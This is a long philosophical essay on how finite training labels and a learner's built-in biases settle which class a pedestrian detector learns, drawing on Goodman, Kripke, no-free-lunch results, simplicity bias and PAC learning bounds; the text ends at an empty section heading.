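The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert proved a broader result in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) restates a version in which every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes/no classification problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features and are either tasty or not. Six of the eight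 possible bowls are labelled. There are four possible ways to label the other two, and whatever a learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in one.

The theorem also covers the choice between learners. Makers of detectors often train several models and keep the one that does best on held-back images. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a scientist who chooses this way with one who always keeps the worst model. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on cases neither has seen.

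Few people would trust an airline that chose its software in the second way, and the usual objection is that the average is the wrong one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving every possible labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert does not recommend that assumption either. He uses it as a tool, and insists that rejecting it does not justify any particular learner, because the problems that actually arise might suit a different one. This disagreement does not affect Mitchell's conclusion that any procedure that takes only labels and returns a class has a bias, whether or not its makers chose it.

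### Six labels and a restricted learner

One kind of bias is a limit on the hypothesis class, the set of classifications a learner can output. Suppose a learner can output only "and" rules, each of which names some of the four features and includes whatever has all the features it names. "Upright and on foot" is such a rule. There are sixteen, counting the empty rule, which names no features and so includes everything.

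The walker has all four features and so satisfies all 16 rules. The lamp post, the dog and the car are not pedestrians, which eliminates five rules, among them "upright" and "living", and leaves 11. The wheelchair user is a pedestrian but is neither upright nor on foot, which eliminates every rule that requires either feature and leaves "human-shaped" and "human-shaped and living". The mannequin eliminates the first, so only "human-shaped and living" remains. Under that rule the skateboarder and the person crawling are also pedestrians, although nobody has labelled either.

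The labels matter as much as the restriction. If the annotators had called the mannequin a pedestrian, the learner would have kept "human-shaped" and rejected "human-shaped and living". A badly chosen restriction can also leave no rule that fits the examples. Suppose the learner could output only "or" rules, which include whatever has at least one of the named features. The lamp post would rule out "upright", the dog "living" and "on foot", and the mannequin "human-shaped", so no feature would be left to build a rule from.

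The "and" rules don't succeed only because there are few of them, as an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. In arithmetic that wraps round at 19, so that the only numbers are 0 to 18, a learner sees that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also matches all three observations, and it gives 9 for 0. The first function belongs to the family of straight lines, and the second to the family of cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Each family has 361 members. A learner restricted to either family would be confident, but the two learners would disagree about the value for 0. Most people feel that the second family is a cheat, built to fit the data, but that feeling is a preference that doesn't come from the three observations.

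The six labelled objects have the same problem, because the four features were a choice. We can replace "on foot" with a feature called "matched", which an object has if it is both upright and on foot, or neither. This loses no information, because anyone who knows whether an object is upright and whether it is matched can work out whether it is on foot. The walker, the wheelchair user and the car are matched, and the other three are not. Here is how many "and" rules remain after each label in the two vocabularies.

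| Label added | Rules left, with "on foot" | Rules left, with "matched" |
|---|---|---|
| Walker: yes | 16 | 16 |
| Lamp post: no | 14 | 14 |
| Dog: no | 11 | 13 |
| Car: no | 11 | 12 |
| Wheelchair user: yes | 2 | 5 |
| Mannequin: no | 1 | 4 |

Two of the four rules left in the last column are "human-shaped and living" and "human-shaped, living and matched". The second defines the class of quedestrians. Given the same six labels, a learner that kept every feature the labelled pedestrians share would return the first class in one vocabulary and quedestrians in the other. The objection that "matched" is artificial is the same one made against grue, and it fails for the same reason.

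Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend treating a learning method as having two inputs, the data and an explicitly stated model that expresses the bias, and asking only that the method do as well as possible relative to that model. The "and" learner is good by this standard because, given enough labels, it finds the right class whenever that class is an "and" rule over the chosen features. Whoever chose the features still has to defend them on other grounds.

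### Natural kinds and natural properties

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people are born with a defensible starting point of this sort. His essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) considers someone learning the word "yellow" from samples. She has to work out how far a thing can differ from the samples and still be yellow, which she can do only if she already finds some differences larger than others. Quine concluded that people and other animals have an innate sense of similarity. Green emeralds seem alike to us, but a green emerald and a blue one do not, even if both are grue.

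Quine then asked why our sense of similarity should suit the world, and answered with natural selection. Creatures that generalise badly tend to die before they have offspring. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea in a toy model. Every creature in an infinite population computes some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures face one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days, the survivors all return those three numbers unchanged. Whether they do better than chance on the fourth day depends on how the population began. If every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in nineteen lives through the fourth day, the same rate as guessing. Selection can favour a good bias that some creatures already have, but it can't produce one from a population with none. Ebtekar and colleagues think real life began with a bias, because simple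 molecular machinery arises more often than complicated machinery.

Their result does not undermine Quine's explanation as biology, since he never claimed to justify induction from nothing. Pedestrians raise a different difficulty. Quine noted that innate similarity is a rough guide. It groups marsupial mice with ordinary mice, for example, while zoology groups them with kangaroos. Science corrects such groupings by finding the kinds that matter for its laws, but it has no laws about pedestrians. The nearest natural kind is probably "human being", which also includes cyclists and drivers, so a detector that marked all of them as pedestrians would fit a natural kind better but would not do what its makers wanted.

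David Lewis, an American philosopher, explained the preference for some classes by facts about the world instead of the learner. He held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language anyone speaks, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits how people use it. Green is more natural than grue, and adding is more natural than quadding, which in his phrase is "worse by a disjunction". Kripke objected that simplicity can help us find a fact about meaning but can't create one. Lewis's account avoids this objection because, on it, naturalness is part of what makes it true that Jones means addition.

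The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main objections to Lewis's account. Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that the account makes it hard to explain how people usually know what they mean without inferring it from the structure of reality. James Shaw, in work published in 2023 and 2024, keeps the core of the idea with less metaphysics. He thinks we mean addition by "plus" because addition is the most regular (in the everyday sense) and uniform way of continuing our clearly good uses of the word.

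Lewis's test does poorly on a class like "pedestrian". A class that includes walkers and wheelchair users but leaves out cyclists already contains a disjunction or a list of exceptions, and the makers want it to. Persequins are surely less natural than living people, so naturalness rules out the wildest rivals. It helps much less in deciding whether a child on a scooter belongs, which is the kind of case that annotators argue over.

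### Simplicity and the language it depends on

People who distrust talk of natural properties often appeal instead to simplicity, or Occam's razor, and favour the rule with fewer conditions. But the number of conditions depends on the language in which the rule is written. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, describes a trick that makes any theory look simple. A new symbol, Ξ, stands for everything the theory asserts, defined so that the theory holds when Ξ = 0, which leaves the theory with one short assumption. A dataset maker could likewise shorten a labelling rule to "mark every quedestrian".

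Scorzato's remedy is to restrict the languages. A formulation counts only if people can directly measure its basic quantities, each with a central value and an unbroken margin of error, and if it predicts the same measurements to the same precision as the original. A theory's simplicity is then the length of its shortest such formulation. Scorzato argues that Ξ generally fails the test, and that grue fails it around the moment of the switch. He claims only that the rule describes how scientists choose theories, not that the theories it selects are more likely to be true.

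A camera measures the light arriving at each pixel, not whether something is alive. If the simple rules are the ones that can be stated briefly in terms of what the camera measures, a detector that prefers simple rules is likely to choose "tall, narrow and darker than the road" over "living person".

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, thinks that the choice of language matters less than Goodman's riddle suggests. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no "green" can define "green" once and refer back to the definition, so its descriptions are longer by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the learning problem grows. The "matched" vocabulary supports this. Four rules fit the six labels, but labelling the skateboarder a pedestrian would eliminate the three that mention "matched", so the odd vocabulary requires one extra label. Aaronson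 doesn't claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks the remaining question is about the world, namely why green fits its structure and grue doesn't.

Ebtekar and colleagues are less reassured, because any dataset is finite. For any ranking of a finite set of classes, there is a language in which the preferred classes have the shortest descriptions, so any preference can be called a preference for simplicity. Hutter, one of the three, and Tor Lattimore had argued in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) for a universal bias towards simplicity that would work in all interesting domains. Wolpert replies that arguments of this type assume one particular weighting of the possible problems and then show that the weighting favours some learners.

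The 2026 paper replaces simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a description is for a learner that already has certain information. The text of *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but for somebody who has a copy, the words "text of Hamlet" are enough. The paper applies this idea to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can fully carry out, which predicts the next observation by combining the predictions of every possible program, weighted by length. In the paper's version, the programs can use whatever information is available beforehand. The paper proves that another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that the predictor's own code already contains information about the data.

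This partly explains why a detector might generalise as people do. A model first trained on millions of captioned photographs may need only a short addition to separate people from mannequins, but a long one to pick out persequins. The bias then comes from the captions, however, which record how other people used words for other pictures, and those people also labelled only finitely many things.

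A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong class without tricks of vocabulary. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe a classifier that seemed to identify criminals accurately from portraits. Critics found that it sorted the photographs by whether the person frowned. Frowning fitted the labels and was much simpler than whatever the researchers thought they were measuring.

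### What neural networks prefer

Restricting the hypothesis class, as the "and" rules do, is a poor model of a modern detector. A large neural network can reproduce almost any labelling of its training images, including a random one, so it excludes hardly any rival classes. By older statistical theory, a model this flexible should do badly on new images, yet networks often do well. Their bias must therefore be a tendency to settle on some classes more readily than others.

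Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this tendency on a larger version of the six-object table, with seven yes/no features and therefore 128 rows, which can be filled in with answers in 2^128 ways. They gave an untrained ten-layer network random parameters a hundred million times and recorded its answers each time. They scored the complexity of each set of answers by how far a standard method could compress it. The frequency of a set of answers fell exponentially as its complexity increased.

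They then trained the network on 64 rows until it got them all right and tested it on the other 64. For comparison, a learner that picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training rows did no better than chance, as Mitchell's argument predicts. The network did well when the true answers followed a simple pattern and badly when they were very complex. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The weakened network did much worse on simple patterns, although it was still about 10^25 times likelier to produce one of the simplest functions than an average one. This bias was too weak because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the bias has to outweigh that growth.

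In the unweakened network, the function that training reached most often was usually simpler than the true one. One would therefore expect a pedestrian detector to learn a simpler class than its makers intended when the intended class has exceptions and the training images contain few of them.

Later researchers have asked where the preference comes from. It might come from the network's design, if most of the parameter settings that fit the training data generalise well, or from gradient descent, the training method that adjusts the parameters in small steps. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two in small networks whose parameters could be only +1 or −1, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They used a technique from statistical physics to estimate the most probable test accuracy of a setting picked at random from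 all those that fit the training images perfectly. The results for their basic network, in per cent of new images classified correctly, were as follows.

| Training images | Digits: random choice | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random choice | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

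With ten categories, guessing would be right 10% of the time. Most of the network's accuracy above that level depends on the training method when there are 30 images, but on the network's design and the labels when there are 600. The gap narrowed in most of the networks tested, though not at every step. The networks and datasets are tiny, and no one has made the same measurement on a detector. But the results show that the built-in preference has at least two sources, and how much each contributes depends on the amount of data.

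Another candidate is weight decay, a routine step in training that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) links small parameters to short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their parameters to a fixed precision, Musat proved that the smallest total size of parameters with which a network can compute a function grows in proportion to K / log K. In the limit, then, forcing the parameters to be small is the same as looking for the shortest program. The theorem concerns the best possible solution and doesn't cover whether training finds it, and it doesn't apply to networks that don't repeat a layer in this way. K also depends on the choice of programming language, so Goodman's question arises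 again about that choice.

Researchers also disagree about what "simple" should mean for a network. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) calls this a fundamental obstacle, because measures based on program length are hard to compute for a real network, and proposes approximating the network by polynomials instead. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures relied on carefully controlled datasets or compared models on different tasks, which makes it hard to rank large models on the same task. So the claim that detectors prefer simple classes is well supported for small networks, but nobody can yet use it to predict how a commercial detector will classify a skateboarder.

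The most useful result for dataset makers may be that the preferred class changes with the amount of data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as sending the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a rule, then any corrections it needs. A crude rule takes fewer bits to state than a subtle one but needs more corrections. The researchers predicted that a learner would begin with simple shortcuts and switch to more complex features only when the bits saved on corrections outweighed the extra bits needed to state the longer rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks went through the same sequence of solutions as the best possible compressor.

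Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule "tall, narrow, upright shape" takes 100 bits to state and mislabels 1% of images, while "living person" takes 1,000 bits and mislabels none. Recording which images are exceptions to the first rule takes about 0.08 bits per image. The first rule and its exceptions therefore give the shorter description up to about 11,000 images, and the second rule does after that. But if the training images contain no exceptions, such as mannequins or people sitting or crawling, the first rule needs no corrections and remains shorter however many images there are. The labels and the bias together still fix a class, but it is the class of tall, narrow, upright shapes.

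### Whether a detector's own responses define the class

The view so far is that the learner's bias selects one class from those that fit the labels. Dispositionalism, the position Kripke spent the most effort rejecting, adds that this class is correct by definition. On a simple version, Jones means addition by the plus sign because she is disposed to answer with the sum, and she means cat by "cat" because she is disposed to apply the word to cats. On the same account, a detector's class consists of everything it would mark.

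The first of Kripke's three problems for this position is that people are finite. Jones has no disposition to add numbers so long that she would die before reading them. A function that agrees with addition on every number she could handle, and gives 5 for anything larger, fits her dispositions as well as addition does. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though nobody will ever take it there. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same glass, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers, and would then no longer be the finite creature whose dispositions were in question.

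A frozen detector, one whose parameters no longer change, doesn't have this problem if it takes single images of a fixed size. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 24 bits for each pixel, can take 2^49,766,400 different values. This number is finite, and the detector has an output for every one of the images. Nobody could run it on all of them, but it could process any one of them without being enlarged or altered. In this respect it is more definite than Jones. Its outputs rule out any quus-like rival to the function from images to boxes that it computes.

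However, the detector's makers wanted a class of people, and the detector classifies pictures of them. It may mark a woman as a pedestrian in one frame of a video and miss her in the next, when she turns sideways. Its dispositions determine its output for each frame, but not whether she belongs to its class. One could stipulate that the frames taken in good conditions decide, but someone would have to specify which conditions are good.

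Kripke's second problem is how to account for error, and it is worse for a detector. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call this a mistake, but if her dispositions settle what she means, she means a function without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. In the same way, if a detector's outputs define its class, a skateboarder it ignores does not count as a pedestrian for that detector. The detector could then never make a mistake, and a manufacturer could put it on the road and claim a perfect record.

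The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jared Warren's 2020 attempt to allow for error. Warren counts only a person's stable dispositions in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking, so a slip made when drunk or exhausted doesn't affect what she means. Critics reply that a set of normal situations helps only if it guarantees that she answers correctly, and that one can't specify such a set without already assuming what she means. The reply seems right for detectors. Discounting what a detector does in fog or with a dirty lens would not remove every error, because the detector that ignores fast skateboarders always does so, even in bright sunshine with a clean lens.

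In 2024, Henry Jackman defended a version on which all of a speaker's dispositions together settle what she means. This helps with Smith, who would presumably change her answer if asked to count two heaps of 19 marbles. Her readiness to withdraw 28 can weigh against her disposition to say it. A detector that takes single images has very few dispositions to correct itself, because it either outputs a box or doesn't, and it has no further response that withdraws the box.

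The third problem is the normativity condition. An engineer who knew every output of a detector would still need another standard to tell whether it ought to produce them.

Kripke also considered the reply that a person could build a machine that embodies the function they mean. If the machine is just a program on paper, the sceptic can reinterpret its instructions as easily as the plus sign. If it is a physical object, its gears can slip or its wires melt, and then it gives answers its designer didn't want. Kripke observed that nothing in the machine itself marks these events as malfunctions, since a designer with strange purposes might have wanted the wires to melt at just that point. Whether the machine has malfunctioned depends on what the designer meant, so the machine can't settle what the designer meant.

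The stored parameters of a neural network record exactly what the machine is to compute, so they supply a standard for the hardware, but not for who counts as a pedestrian. If a faulty memory chip changes one parameter and the car stops detecting pedestrians at dusk, an engineer can compare the chip's contents with the original file and show that the chip is wrong. But nobody wrote the file to express an intention. A training program produced it from the labels, and comparing the file with itself will not show whether it is wrong about skateboarders. In practice nobody treats the parameters as final, and when annotators disagree with a detector, its makers change them.

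## The view that examples need only settle cases like themselves

Labels and built-in preferences together select one class, but it may not be the class the makers had in mind. Perhaps this matters less than the sceptics suggest. Nobody will ever need a detector's output for most of the images a camera could record, and a carmaker might be content with a detector that rarely misclassifies the people and objects its cars pass. On this view, labels need only settle cases like the labelled examples.

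The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the idea an exact form in 1984, in what researchers now call "probably approximately correct" learning. Gilbert Harman introduced it to philosophers in a series of lectures and a 2007 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, requiring a learner to make no errors is "not realistic", because several classes may fit the examples unless the learner has seen every possible case, and because the examples may be unrepresentative. To allow for the first problem, the theory lets the learner get a small share of future cases wrong, written ε. To allow for the second, it accepts a small probability, written δ, that an unrepresentative sample will make the learner do worse.

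### How many examples are enough

The theory treats cases as random draws from an urn that never changes. Each kind of case has a fixed probability, each draw is independent of the others, and the training examples and the future cases come from the same urn. Every example has the correct label, and the correct class belongs to the hypothesis class H. If H contains |H| classes, it is enough to have m examples, where

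m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

and ln is the natural logarithm. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, state the bound in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, any class in H that fits all m examples is wrong about at most a share ε of future cases.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, gives a short proof. Suppose a class is wrong about more than 1% of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 0.99, and 741 independent examples with probability below 0.99^741, or about 1 in 1,700. If H contains 82 classes, the probability that at least one such class fits all 741 examples is at most 82 times that bound, or about 4.8%.

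If a rule may also name features that a thing must lack, there are 82 "and" rules over the four features of the six-object table. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which gives 3^4 = 81 rules, and one more rule includes nothing. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 × (4.41 + 3.00), so 741 examples are enough. The six labelled objects already leave only one of these rules because somebody picked them to be informative. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for random draws, however common or rare each kind of case is, and random draws from a street would include many cars and hardly any mannequins.

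An unrestricted learner can output any of the 2^16 = 65,536 classes that four binary features allow, which gives a bound of 1,409 examples. The gap between this bound and the one for a restricted learner grows quickly as the number of features increases.

| Yes/no features | Possible descriptions | Examples needed, "and" rules | Examples needed, any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 741 | 1,409 |
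| 10 | 1,024 | 1,399 | 71,278 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,497 | about 73 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 3,596 | about 74 billion |

The last column grows by about 69 examples for every possible description, so an unrestricted learner needs far more examples than there are possible descriptions. Neural networks do little better. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters could compute up to 2^320,000,000 different functions, for which the bound is about 22 billion examples. As Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) note in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the standard theorems can't explain why modern networks do well with much smaller training sets.

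The mathematical reason for holding images back from training is that a test on new cases avoids this difficulty. Once training is over there is only one class to assess, so |H| is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the bound falls to 300 examples whatever the size of the network. If a detector gives the right answer on 300 fresh random cases, its makers can be 95% confident that it errs on at most 1% of such cases.

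### Rare cases

The unrestricted learner has a bound, even though it has no basis for classifying descriptions it hasn't seen, because there are only sixteen descriptions and the common ones soon turn up. A description that makes up more than 1% of cases has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being absent from 1,409 random draws, so the learner can almost certainly look up the answer for each common description. It can only guess at the rest, but the unseen descriptions together probably make up no more than 1% of future cases. The guarantee limits the total probability of the cases the learner gets wrong, so it can hold without the examples settling any unseen description.

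Suppose that one in 100,000 of the objects a car passes is a person crawling across the road. The chance that at least one such person appears among 741 random examples is about 0.7%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300,000 examples. Yet if a manufacturer's cars together pass a million objects a day, they will pass about ten such people daily. The detector could miss all of them and stay far below its permitted error rate of 1%. It could also miss every wheelchair user in any city where wheelchair users make up less than 1% of the objects that cars pass.

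Engineers can choose a smaller ε, but the number of examples needed rises in proportion to 1/ε. An error rate of one in a million requires about 7.4 million independent, correctly labelled examples, even for the learner with only 82 rules. Successive frames of a video are not independent.

Walkinshaw and colleagues demonstrate the problem, although they present it as an advantage. They use the bound to decide how many random tests software needs before further tests are unlikely to reach new parts of the code. Their example program classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. It has 16 blocks of code, and with ε and δ both at 0.1 the bound is 199 tests. When they drew the lengths at random from 1 to 10, an equilateral triangle had a probability of 1 in 100, and test 112 was the first to reach the line of code for it. With lengths from 1 to 100, the probability would be 1 in 10,000.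 The bound would still be 199, but the chance of drawing at least one equilateral triangle in 199 tests would be about 2%. A bound that doesn't depend on how rare each case is will suit a tester who cares about typical behaviour, but a safety engineer may care most about rare cases such as the equilateral triangles.

### When the road differs from the training set

According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the theory makes no assumptions about the distribution of the examples, but this is "mitigated" by the requirement that future cases come from the same distribution. If they don't, the bound no longer applies, even when the change looks trivial.

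Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. Then somebody shows the network a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Two rules fit every training label. One labels each photograph by the animal in it. The other does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when it is yellow. A network can represent either rule about equally easily, and nothing in the standard theory excludes the second. Aaronson and colleagues call this a modern version of Goodman's grue.

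They also calculate how many more examples a learner needs when its training set doesn't match operation. For every group of cases that makes up at least a share ε of operation, they divide the group's frequency in training by its frequency in operation. If the lowest of these ratios is ρ, the learner needs as many examples as the original theorem requires for an error rate of ερ. For instance, if the worst-represented group is a tenth as common in training as on the road, the learner with 82 rules needs 7,403 examples instead of 741. Dataset makers don't sample the road at random, but adding extra images of night or rain does little harm as long as nothing common on the road becomes very rare in the set.

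But if some group that makes up 1% of operation never occurs in training, ρ is zero and no number of examples is enough. Images recorded after the training set closed make up all of operation and none of training, so the condition fails for every detector unless someone decides in advance that a difference in date isn't a difference between cases. Goodman's riddle is about what entitles anyone to decide that. Even a detector that receives only pixels can respond to things that change with the date, such as the tint of next year's camera.

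### What could justify the assumption

Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, traces the assumption to the uniformity of nature, the principle that the world will not change drastically, so that people can use the past to infer the future. David Hume saw that experience alone can't prove this principle. However many apples with seeds someone has cut open, the next one could logically have none. Ratti adds that a learner needs an inductive bias as well as uniformity.

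Ratti thinks that the uniformity assumption is harmless in the natural sciences. We can expect DNA to behave next year as it did last year, so a model that has learned to find where cells begin to copy a gene should still find those places. The assumption is more doubtful where human choices matter, partly because people respond unpredictably to policies based on predictions about them. Pedestrian detection depends both on human bodies, which hardly change, and on what people choose to wear, carry and ride. A training set from before electric scooters became common would contain few people standing still while travelling at 20 km/h. If people learn that automated cars always stop, some may begin to walk out in front of them. Ratti's objection concerns models that forecast what people will do. A detector only identifies who is there, so the objection applies mainly to how often each kind of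 case occurs.

Spelda and Stritecky (2021), in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe the release of a model as a contract that comes into force when the model scores well enough on its test set. The model's inductions about new images are then good only if the people who released it were right in their own induction that the place of use would resemble the test data. Spelda and Stritecky argue that learning theory can't justify this human induction without circularity. Its theorems assume that all the cases come from one source, or at least that their order makes no difference, and both assumptions are already claims about unobserved cases. Training on many different environments, and keeping only the regularities that hold in all of them, lets a model tolerate more variation, but somebody still has to predict that new environments will differ no more than the old ones did.

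Spelda and Stritecky therefore give up on showing that a model is reliable and instead try to show that it is the best choice available. They borrow a method from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who records how each competing method has performed and averages their next predictions, giving more weight to methods with more past success. The average's success rate falls short of the best method's by at most 1.78 × √(ln k / n), where k is the number of methods and n the number of predictions so far. With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 after 100,000. This result doesn't assume that nature is uniform, but it only compares methods, so the best of ten poor detectors may still be poor. The record also has to include the right answers. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that late answers increase losses in the short run, and on a road the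 right answer may be known only when a collision happens.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask whether trained models make predictions in the sense used by philosophers of science. In that sense, a theory accommodates a fact if someone constructed the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact otherwise. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. Had Einstein adjusted the theory until it gave the right bending, the agreement would have been weaker evidence for it. For a trained model, the corresponding question is whether training selected the model to give this output for this input.

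A correct output for an image in the training set is plainly accommodation. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the same is true for a new image from the same source. Training selects a model to fit the patterns in the images, they say, and the new image contains only patterns that the selection has already taken into account. An image from another source has some of those patterns and some others, so a correct output is part accommodation and part prediction. A correct output would be pure prediction only if the image shared no patterns with the training set, and then it would be luck.

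They trained a network to detect cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital, then gave it images from a second, which stained its slides differently. For each new image they measured the average distance to the ten most similar training images, as the network represents them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The outputs for images least like the training images, which come closest to being predictions, were thus the most likely to be false.

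This fits the view that examples settle only cases like themselves. It also shows how little a good test score proves, since a network that relied on the first hospital's stain would do just as well on that hospital's held-back slides. But Pizzochero and Ratti go too far in calling every success on new images from the same source pure accommodation. A network that had only memorised its training images would fail on new ones, so success rules out mere memorisation.

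### Keeping the road like the training set

Engineers who can't prove that the road will resemble the training set can still increase the resemblance by restricting the operating conditions, for example to certain streets in daylight and dry weather, which keeps the car away from many cases that the set lacks. A partial match can be enough. Aaronson and colleagues prove that if the correct class depends on only a few features, and the learner considers only classes of that kind, the guarantee carries over to any road that matches the training set on the features that the correct class and the learned class use, however much everything else changes. For example, a learner that considers only single-feature rules never considers the rule that swaps cats and dogs, since that rule needs both the animal and the pixel.

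Goodman would ask who chose the list of features. In practice, a detector can fail even when road scenes match the training examples on the features that matter, because it may also use a feature that never varied in training but differs on the road. Engineers therefore have to know which features their detector uses, but they seldom do when it is a large neural network.

Engineers can also monitor the road and withdraw the detector when conditions change. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled cases from the place of use, and that may refuse to return a class. Any class it returns must have a low error rate on the new cases, and it must return one, with high probability, whenever the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. The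 paper gives efficient methods for some simple kinds of class. For others, such as classes in which a thing never loses its membership by gaining a feature, checking takes much longer than learning. With d features, the time needed grows roughly as 2^√d for an ordinary learner, but as 2^d for one that must also check.

Cruder monitors need fewer resources but let mistakes through. In the hospital experiment, a monitor that rejected every image with a distance above 0.21 would have kept nine in ten of the correct outputs and at least half of the wrong ones.

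A detector could instead decide case by case whether to refuse. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) studies learners that mark the cases on which they are certain to be right. If the correct class is in H and all the classes in H that fit the labels agree about a case, their shared answer must be correct, however rare the case and wherever it comes from. Suppose the annotators had labelled every object in the table except the mannequin. Two "and" rules would remain, "human-shaped" and "human-shaped and living". Both include the person crawling, so the learner could answer that case with certainty, but it would have to refuse the mannequin. The sample-size bound never gives such a guarantee about a particular case. The learner's guarantee depends entirely on the restriction to "and" rules, since an unrestricted learner would have to refuse every case without a label.

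The simplest safeguard is to repeat the test. Each month a manufacturer could draw a few hundred cases at random from its cars' recordings, have people label them and compare the labels with the detector's output. This catches the effects of a changed camera or a new kind of vehicle once they become common, and the images can be added to the training set. But a rival classification that departs from the intended one only after the latest test would pass every test so far. Defenders of this view have to concede this to the sceptic. They can reply that the world has rarely behaved like that, but this reply also infers future cases from past ones.

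People who hold this view also assume that every case the car meets has a correct answer, which Kripke's sceptic would not grant. An error rate is the share of cases in which the detector's answer differs from the correct one, so it exists only if there are correct answers. If there is none for a person crawling across the road, a larger sample will not supply one. In a monthly test, engineers deal with the problem by asking annotators what they would call such a person and counting the reply as the truth.

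## The view that the continuing practice of labellers fixes the class

On this view, whether a person crawling across the road is a pedestrian depends on how people who use the label go on using it, which includes correcting each other and changing their minds. Engineers who count the annotators' reply as the truth may instead think of it as an estimate of a fact that doesn't depend on this practice. If the view is right, the sceptics were looking in the wrong place when they searched a set of examples, or one person's mind, for something that settles the next case.

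### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke found a view of this kind in Wittgenstein and called it a sceptical solution because it concedes the sceptic's main point, that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it then gives up the assumption that her uses of the plus sign can be correct or incorrect only if there is such a fact. Kripke asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and what they gain by saying it.

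Under Kripke's test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may say that Jones means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if her wrong answers still seem to come from the same procedure. She can still pass if she answers 115 to 68 + 57, probably because she forgot to carry, but not if she answers 5. The test is useful because anyone buying five apples wants a grocer who counts as other people do.

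Martin Kusch, who defends the solution in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), divides Kripke's argument that meaning depends on a community into three steps. The first is that the idea of something determining a speaker's meaning in advance is unsatisfactory. The second replaces the conditions under which "Jones means addition" would be true with the conditions under which people may assert it. The third is that the conditions people actually use leave no room for a rule that one person follows privately, because Jones must be able to be wrong. If nobody else ever judges her answers, whatever seems right to her is right, and Wittgenstein remarks that we then can't talk about "right" at all.

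A company can test new annotators in the same way, by giving them images that experienced colleagues have already labelled. A newcomer who overlooks a man half hidden by a van has made an ordinary mistake. But one who marks every walker except those in hats hasn't grasped the label, even if hats are so rare that he scores higher than the first newcomer.

Kripke warned against turning the test into a definition of the correct answer, on which 125 would be right because nearly everyone would give it. That would be the theory that a speaker's dispositions settle what she means, with a community in place of the speaker, and he thought at least some of the same objections would apply. His solution describes how people decide whether to accept someone as a member of their community, so it settles less about new cases than a dataset maker might hope.

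### Custom, training and agreement

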